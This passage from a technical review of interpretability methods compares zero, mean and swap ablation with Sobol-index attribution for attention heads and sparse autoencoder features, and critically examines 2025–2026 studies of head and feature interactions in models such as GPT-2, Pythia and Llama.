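Guo and colleagues used Jansen's formula to compute the layer rankings mentioned earlier. They published the method in June 2026 as Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition. They studied GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-1.5B on recalling facts, identifying the indirect object of a sentence and continuing a repeated sequence, with 500 pairs of prompts for each task. They swapped each layer's output at the last token with its output on the paired prompt, and separately set the layer's output at that token to zero.

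The output in this study is the logit margin between a right and a wrong answer, not an SAE feature, so the results don't measure how much heads interact at a feature's threshold. But we could apply the method to a later feature by recording its activation in the same runs.

On factual recall, GPT-2 Small's first MLP layer had the highest swap index, 0.181, although standard methods ranked it much lower. In one example, the researchers replaced this layer's output on "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", and the correct answer fell from 1st to 95th place in the model's predictions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention layer had the highest index.

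The researchers then varied the donors to find out what information the layer carries. They used 141 pairs for each comparison.

| Donor prompt | First MLP | Attention in layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| Same relation | 0.081 | little change |

A relation here is a kind of fact, such as who owns something or where it is. The first MLP's index falls most when the donor has the same relation, so the MLP's output at the last token mainly carries the relation. The attention layer mainly carries the subject. Choosing donors this way would also work for SAE features, since it can show which property of the text makes a head matter.

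The swaps also confirm that the first MLP acts largely through later layers. When Guo and colleagues held those layers at their original outputs, the average squared effect of swapping the first MLP fell by 82%, so a table of its direct contributions would have missed most of its effect.

Their comparison with zero ablation is harder to interpret. They subtract the zero index (the same formula with zero as the replacement) from the swap index, and conclude that the layer carries content if the difference is positive. But suppose a layer's effect on the margin is linear, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean squared change in the margin is then 2σ² for random swaps and μ² + σ² for zero ablation. If μ is zero, the swap index is automatically twice the zero index. The ratio for the first MLP was 2.31, only slightly above 2.

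The researchers also checked the result with mean ablation. The difference stayed positive, but it always would in the linear case, because mean ablation changes the margin by only σ² in mean square. Mean ablation with the squared measure also ranked the first MLP first, so the MLP's high rank may owe as much to squaring the changes as to swapping. Squaring prevents positive and negative changes from cancelling in the average. Replacing the layer's output with random noise gave an index of 0.101, which suggests that part of the swap's effect is general disruption.

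### The error bound and its warning sign

Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how far their index can be from the Sobol total index under the product distribution:

error ≤ (16 B ε_int + 3 ε_dep) / v_0

B is an upper limit on the output's size, and v_0 is a lower limit on its variance under the product distribution. The interchange error ε_int measures how far the outcome of a swap is from that of an exact random redraw. The dependence error ε_dep measures how much correlations between components change the output's variance or the average squared effect of a redraw. The bound holds only if 4 B ε_int + ε_dep is at most half of v_0.

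For an SAE on one layer's head outputs, random donors make ε_int zero, because the contributions determine the activation exactly. The bound is then 3 ε_dep / v_0. It guarantees an error below 0.1 only if correlations change the variance by at most a thirtieth of v_0. For the two-head feature with both heads on for 8% of tokens, correlation raises the variance from 0.0099 to 0.0736, so the bound doesn't apply. Rare features have small variances, so even slight correlations can make the bound useless. Shuffling all the columns eliminates the dependence error.

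Guo and colleagues chose each donor from the ten prompts most similar in logit margin and in the sizes of the layers' contributions, to keep the swapped outputs realistic. For a one-layer feature, similar donors reintroduce the interchange error. If every donor had the same contribution as the original token, the index would be zero however important the head was. The choice of donors hardly mattered in the factual recall test, where the first MLP's index stayed between 0.12 and 0.19 for every donor pool, including random donors.

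Since a true total index can't exceed one, the researchers exclude any layer whose estimate does. This happened for 3 of 72 combinations of layer and task in GPT-2 Small, all in the first layer. In a repeated sequence where the correct next word was "refining", swapping the first MLP moved that word from 1st to 3,408th place and raised the ranking of words from the donor prompt. This check catches gross failures, but the two-head example shows that an estimate below one can still be badly wrong.

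### Replacing a head with zero, its mean or another output

Zero ablation is the simplest way to remove a head, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and need not be neutral. Mean ablation instead uses the head's average output over a set of texts. The paper also lists optimal ablation, which uses the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

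*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean and its variation around the mean. Zero ablation removes both, mean ablation removes only the variation, and swap ablation replaces the variation with the variation from another token. If head j's contribution has mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j, the three ablations change the pre-activation as follows.

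| Replacement | Average change | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −μ_j | μ_j² + σ_j² |
| Mean | 0 | σ_j² |
| Output on a random token | 0 | 2σ_j² |

*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation to test whether a model can still do a task without certain heads. Zero ablation removes a head's mean output along with its variation, which is right for that test. The Sobol indices concern only the variation, so they correspond to swapping head outputs.

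The threshold also causes a problem if we look only at the average activation. When each head is independently on for 10% of tokens, the feature that needs both heads has an average activation of 0.01. Setting head 1 to zero lowers the average to 0. Setting head 1 to its mean of 0.1 gives an activation of 0.1 whenever head 2 is on, which is 10% of the time, so the average stays at 0.01. Random swaps also leave it at 0.01. The average therefore makes head 1 look indispensable under zero ablation but irrelevant under mean ablation and random swaps. Jansen's formula uses the squared changes from the swaps and gives head 1 a total index of 91%.

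### An induction feature in Gemma 2

An experiment from May 2026 shows how much this choice can matter for a real SAE feature. An independent researcher trained a TopK SAE with about 16,000 features on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature responded strongly to repeated tokens in 2,000 artificial sequences, each containing a pair of tokens and then the first of them again. The researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time and measured the change in the feature.

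| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 appeared to drive the feature under zero ablation, but no head did under mean ablation. The researcher attributes the disagreement to head outputs never being exactly zero in training. Ablating head 6 reduced a different feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both methods, so they don't always disagree.

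A large constant contribution could also explain the result for head 3. The researcher took the mean over the same artificial sequences, all of which contain a repeated token. If head 3 adds roughly the same amount to the feature on each of them, mean ablation leaves that amount in place. The mean-ablation result therefore doesn't rule out that head 3 detects the repetition.

The increases need another explanation. If a ReLU feature's heads vary independently, mean ablation can't raise its average activation, because a contribution above the mean raises the ReLU's output at least as much as one equally far below the mean lowers it. The increases may come from correlation between the heads, the SAE's use of TopK, or the normalisation step and MLP layer between the heads and the feature.

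The researcher cautions that the experiment covers one model and one layer. The qualitative finding held for three training runs of the SAE, but the effect sizes come from a single run. The experiment didn't include swap ablation, other SAE sizes or natural text. The mean-ablation result could mean that many heads each contribute a little, or that several heads can replace one another.

A swap-based index would measure how much the feature changes on individual sequences, even if increases and decreases cancel in the average. The researcher could compare two sets of donors. Donors from the other artificial sequences would show whether head 3 explains differences in the feature among those sequences. Donors from texts without repetition would show whether the feature depends on something head 3 contributes to all the artificial sequences. Swapping several heads at once, using donors from the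 texts without repetition, could help to tell whether the heads can replace one another or each contribute a little. If they can replace one another, the feature should stay on until the last of them is swapped, whereas many small contributions should make it weaken with each additional head swapped.

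## Interactions and threshold crossings measured in real models

No published study appears to have measured Sobol indices, or any other functional ANOVA, for an SAE feature with attention heads as the inputs. The interaction shares above 90% predicted from normally distributed contributions therefore remain untested on trained models.

Several studies come close to measuring how attention heads interact in producing an SAE feature. Kissane and colleagues use decoder weights and linear contributions to credit heads for SAE features, but neither score has an interaction term. Guo and colleagues estimate total indices for layers and some single heads, but their output is a logit margin, not an SAE feature. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) applies functional ANOVA to a model's activations, but its inputs are three variables in the prompt, not attention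 heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into simpler subcomponents and finds that those in attention layers usually span several heads. This suggests that heads often share computations, but it doesn't show whether their effects are additive.

The closest evidence comes from two experiments on SAE features and from studies that remove several components at once. One of the experiments measures how often features cross the threshold, and the other measures how their effects combine.

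### How often an intervention switches features on or off

A feature's margin is how far its pre-activation must move, with all others held fixed, before the feature switches on or off. For a ReLU feature the margin is the pre-activation s, and for a JumpReLU feature it is s − θ, where θ is the cutoff. With TopK it depends on the other features:

margin of an active feature = s − max(0, the (k+1)th largest pre-activation)

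margin of an inactive feature = s − max(0, the kth largest pre-activation)

In each case the margin is positive when the feature is on and negative when it is off. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, introduced this definition and tested how often interventions exceed the margin, using five public pairs of TopK SAEs for the small language models Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Each pair reads the residual stream at two consecutive layers, and each SAE keeps 16 or 32 of its 32,768 features. At 512 token positions, Li zeroed each active feature of the earlier SAE in turn and recomputed the later SAE's features.

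Removing one earlier feature changed which features the later SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. Such a feature's activation typically moved 6 to 10 times as far as its pre-activation, because the activation jumped between zero and roughly the cutoff. Reducing the earlier feature by 10% changed the selection in only 19% to 25% of cases.

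Li also tested a pair of ReLU SAEs. Removing a feature pushed at least one later feature across zero in 69% of cases, nearly as often as with TopK, but the features that crossed carried only 5% of the squared change. ReLU features that switched off were usually close to zero already. The ReLU and TopK SAEs also differ in their training, so the threshold rule may not explain the whole gap, although the two rules do make features behave differently at the threshold.

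The next table compares two ways of predicting the later activations. Both begin with a linear estimate of how each pre-activation will change. An ordinary attribution graph applies these changes only to the features that were active before the intervention. Li's margin graph applies them to every feature and then selects the top k again. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and predicting no change gives an error of 1.

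| SAE pair | Feature removed, old selection | Feature removed, new selection | Feature reduced by 10%, old selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 |
| TopK, Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 |

These are median errors. Linear attribution is a good predictor of the effect of removing one feature for the ReLU pair, but for the TopK pairs it is good only when the intervention is small.

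Li's experiment differs from dividing credit among heads because it removed SAE features rather than heads, and because a full transformer layer, including its MLP, lies between the two SAEs. Li's main results also come from removing one feature at a time, which can't show whether two features interact.

The 5% for the ReLU pair therefore doesn't estimate an interaction share. The earlier example had 12 equal heads with normally distributed contributions and a feature that fires on 1% of tokens. If we redraw one head's contribution in that example, cases where the feature switches on or off account for about 49% of the average squared change. If we divide the same variation among many more heads, each redraw becomes smaller and this percentage falls towards zero, but the interaction share rises slightly, from 93.6% to about 95%.

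Li's experiment also starts from one token and asks what a small change does there, whereas a Sobol index compares tokens across a dataset.

### A cutoff that heads can move

With TopK, a head can also move the cutoff through its contributions to other features. As in an earlier example, a head can switch a feature off by raising a competitor. Removing a head can also switch a feature off.

In the running example, the pre-activation is 2. Suppose k is 2 and the two strongest other features have pre-activations of 5 and 1.5, so the example feature ranks second. A fourth head contributes 0 to the example feature and −1 to the feature at 1.5. If we remove that head, the competing feature rises to 2.5 and ranks second instead. The example feature's activation drops from 2 to 0, although its pre-activation is still 2.

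The opposite can also happen. Removing the third head lowers the example feature's pre-activation to 1, below the competitor's 1.5, so the feature switches off. But if the third head also contributes 1 to the competitor, removing it lowers the competitor to 0.5 and the example feature stays on.

Li proves the general rule for the case where the layer between the SAEs responds linearly. If an active feature's own pre-activation changes by less than its margin, the feature can switch off only if a competitor's pre-activation also changes and the two changes add up to at least the margin.

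In a control experiment, Li let features enter and leave according to their predicted pre-activations but held the cutoff at its old value. For the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, the median error was 0.516, compared with 0.033 when the cutoff could move. Both figures combine results from removing a feature, halving it and reducing it by 10%.

A head can therefore have a nonzero total Sobol index for a TopK feature even when the feature's encoder weights for that head are all zero. Suppose k is 1 and all biases are zero. Head 1 contributes 2 to feature F on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest. Head 2 contributes nothing to F, but on an independent half of the tokens it contributes 3 to feature G. Then F fires only when head 1 is on and head 2 is off, as in the earlier example of a suppressing head, so head 2 again has a total index of 2/3. Direct feature attribution gives head 2 no credit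 for F on any token.

### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

Selecting again predicts the later SAE's features much better, but it predicted the model's behaviour worse in Li's test on subject-verb agreement, which used the Pythia-70M SAEs at layers 3 and 4. For 4,893 interventions, Li wrote each method's predicted activations back into the model and compared the resulting change in its preference for the correct verb form with the change that the real intervention caused. The average error was 0.285 for the new selection, 0.146 for the old one, and 0.237 for predicting no change.

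This happens because, when one feature replaces another in a TopK SAE, the decoder removes one direction and adds a different one, each at about the size of the cutoff, however little the model's own vector has moved. On the five TopK pairs, the decoded change from entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's actual change. In the real model, the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct changes at the same time and cancels the excess, but Li's test held that part at its old value.

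This evidence comes from one task and one pair of SAEs, but the problem would also affect credit among heads. A head may switch on a TopK feature while hardly changing the vector that later layers receive. The credit would be correct for the feature, but we would learn little from it about the model's output.

### Interactions among features that are already active

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measured an interaction share directly. The inputs are SAE features, and the output is a measure of the model's behaviour, such as the difference between two logits.

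For each prompt, the experiment randomly kept or removed each of the 16 most active features at one token position. The rest of the activation stayed the same, including the part that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. The experiment ran the rest of the model for 384 random subsets, fitted a sum of single-feature effects to 256 of them and tested the fit on the other 128. The additivity residual is the share of the output's variance that the best such sum can't explain.

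If each feature stays or goes independently, the residual is exactly an ANOVA interaction share. The best sum of single-feature effects then consists of the mean and the first-order terms, which leaves every term for two or more features:

additivity residual = 1 − (S_1 + … + S_16)

The main experiments cover six behaviours in each of Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 prompts in each of the 18 settings. The median residual ranged from 0.015, for Mistral identifying the indirect object of a sentence, to 0.082, for Llama choosing a gendered pronoun, so single-feature effects explained more than 90% of the variance in the median prompt of every setting.

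Part of this could arise because the layers after the SAE respond almost linearly to any small set of changes. A control test replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 other vectors that span the same space and have the same sum. The SAE features had a lower median residual in all 18 settings. The gap was large for subject-verb agreement in Mistral (0.022 against 0.120) but negligible for number comparison in the same model (0.065 against 0.066).

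The residual also depends on the layer. For copying a name in GPT-2 Small, it fell from 0.298 at layer 4 to 0.013 at layer 10. Fewer layers remain after a late SAE, so the features have less computation in which to interact. The rotated vectors showed the same decline in eight of nine comparisons. In Llama, the residual on the copying task instead rose from 0.200 at layer 8 to 0.256 at layer 27.

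Small residuals can still affect which combination of features looks best. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.9782 to 0.9959, and the correlation improved in all 18 settings. The same number of randomly chosen three-feature terms did worse than the pair terms in every setting. Across new random subsets for the same prompts, the residuals typically varied by about 14%, but the rank correlations by only 0.4%.

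Interactions were much larger in a steering experiment. The researchers added combinations of 16 published feature directions to Llama, each at its own layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The effects of individual directions left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained on held-out combinations, and adding pair terms lowered this to 39%. These figures include fitting error as well as interactions. Accuracy also involves a threshold, because an answer counts only if its logit is the highest of the ten options. In addition, directions added at earlier layers pass through the later layers where others are added.

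### Why the small residuals don't settle the question for heads

The residuals of Ma and colleagues measure what happens after the features have been computed. Each feature either keeps its activation on the prompt or is set to zero, and the threshold is not applied again. The residuals therefore don't capture interactions among the heads that feed a feature, which occur earlier.

A logit can be additive in features and still depend heavily on interactions between heads. Suppose a logit is the sum of two features, each of which fires only when both heads in its own separate pair are on. Each of the four heads is on for 10% of tokens, independently of the others. The additivity residual for features is zero, but interactions between heads explain 82% of the logit's variance, the same share as for either feature alone.

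The measured interaction share can also depend on how subsets are chosen. Ma and colleagues keep each feature with probability one half, whereas the feature that needs both heads had its largest interaction share when the heads were rarely on.

The same design would work for heads that feed a one-layer SAE. On a token where a feature is active, we could keep or remove each head at random and recompute the activation from the remaining contributions. In the running example, the additivity residual is 39%. With a bias of −1 instead of −4, it is 2%, because the threshold affects only the empty subset out of eight. The result would apply to one token and a zero baseline rather than a dataset, but it would show whether heads interact on the tokens where a feature fires.

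### Removing several heads together

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of interactions among heads. It tests GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three heads that copy the right name to the output and eight backup heads that take over when those three are missing.

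| Heads set to zero | Sum of the single-head drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The numbers are drops in the logit margin between the two names, which is 2.57 in the intact model. Removing all 11 heads lowers the margin by almost twice the sum of their separate effects. More than half of the 1.30 drop, 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, appears only when both groups are missing. Random sets of 11 heads had roughly additive effects, so the interaction is specific to these heads and isn't a general result of removing many.

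Scores that measure one head at a time in the intact model identify the backup heads poorly. The best reached 0.665 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gong and colleagues measured how much each head's effect grows when the three main heads are removed, and this score reached 0.941. They prove that the change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of all interaction terms between that head and the removed set. A researcher can therefore measure a head's combined interactions with a chosen set without estimating each term.

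This interaction comes from a change in the backup heads rather than from a feature's threshold. Their direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.57 to 1.68 after the main heads are removed. Only heads in later layers can respond this way, so removing a head doesn't change what the other heads in its layer contribute to a one-layer SAE feature.

With fixed contributions, a ReLU feature shows the opposite pattern. If two heads both support the feature, removing them together never lowers the activation by more than the sum of the separate drops, because the first removal leaves less activation for the second to remove. With a JumpReLU feature, the joint drop can exceed that sum. For example, if three heads contribute 3, 1 and 1, with no bias and a cutoff of 3.5, the activation is 5. Removing either of the smaller heads lowers it by 1, but removing both brings the sum to 3, below the cutoff,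 and the activation falls by 5.

This affects how to read an experiment on Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed SAE features in pairs and triples and measured the effects on features in a later layer. The joint effect averaged 0.74 times the sum of the single effects for pairs and 0.59 times the sum for triples. Of 5,000 cases with a significant effect, only 7 had a joint effect larger than the sum. Kendiukhov concludes that the model has no logic gates that need several features at once.

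That doesn't follow, because such a gate also makes removing the inputs together less damaging than the sum of removing each one separately. For the earlier feature that needs both of its heads, removing either head or both lowers the activation by 1, so the ratio is 0.5. In the running example, the three single drops add up to 5 and the joint drop is 2, so the ratio is 0.4. Ratios below one can therefore mean that inputs duplicate each other or that the feature requires all of them. To tell these apart, we would have to check what each input does with the others absent.

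The experiment also covers only eight sets of three features, which Kendiukhov chose mostly from shared biological pathways. It measures effects in Cohen's d, a difference in means divided by the standard deviation. If removing more features changes the standard deviation, the standardised effects may not add up even when the activations do.

### Weak evidence for additive heads and redundant trios

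Heads don't always interact strongly. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B repeats irrelevant words from its prompt. For example, in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence makes "Tokyo" a more likely completion of the second. Zheng and Shi set groups of heads to zero and recorded the margin between the right answer and the distracting one. A regression on which groups were missing explained 57.2% of the variation, and adding interaction terms between the groups raised this only to 57.8%.

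But each group counts as one input here, so any interaction among heads within a group is included in that group's own effect. About 42% of the variation also remains unexplained, with or without the interaction terms.

Another of their results hints at interactions inside the groups. They ranked heads with a search over all relation types, removed progressively more of them in that order, and measured how much of the margin lost to the distracting sentence came back. Removing the first 20 heads restored 21% of the loss, the first 40 restored 72%, and the first 80 restored 146%. If effects were additive and the ranking went from strongest to weakest, the second 20 heads couldn't restore more than the first 20, but they restored more than twice as much. However, the search optimises many heads at once, so its ranking needn't follow their individual strength.

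*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) reports interactions among trios of heads within a layer. Bouchaffra recorded the position each head attended to most on 500 maths problems and computed how much information these positions share across heads. Every trio had a negative interaction term, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy. This measures how heads vary together, but heads can share a lot of information even when their effects on a feature are additive.

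The numbers may reflect the sample size. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads shares 6.215 units of information. That is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest value that 500 examples allow, and pairs would reach it if each head had a different attention pattern on every example. Any two heads would then appear to predict each other perfectly, even if they were unrelated. The GPT-2 results fit the same explanation. If one head's patterns sometimes repeat and have an entropy of about 5.4, while the other heads' patterns never repeat, every pair with that head shares about 5.4 units and every trio with it has an interaction term of the same size. Bouchaffra reports pair values from about 5.4 to 6.2, and −5.403 for a trio that includes the head with the lower entropy.
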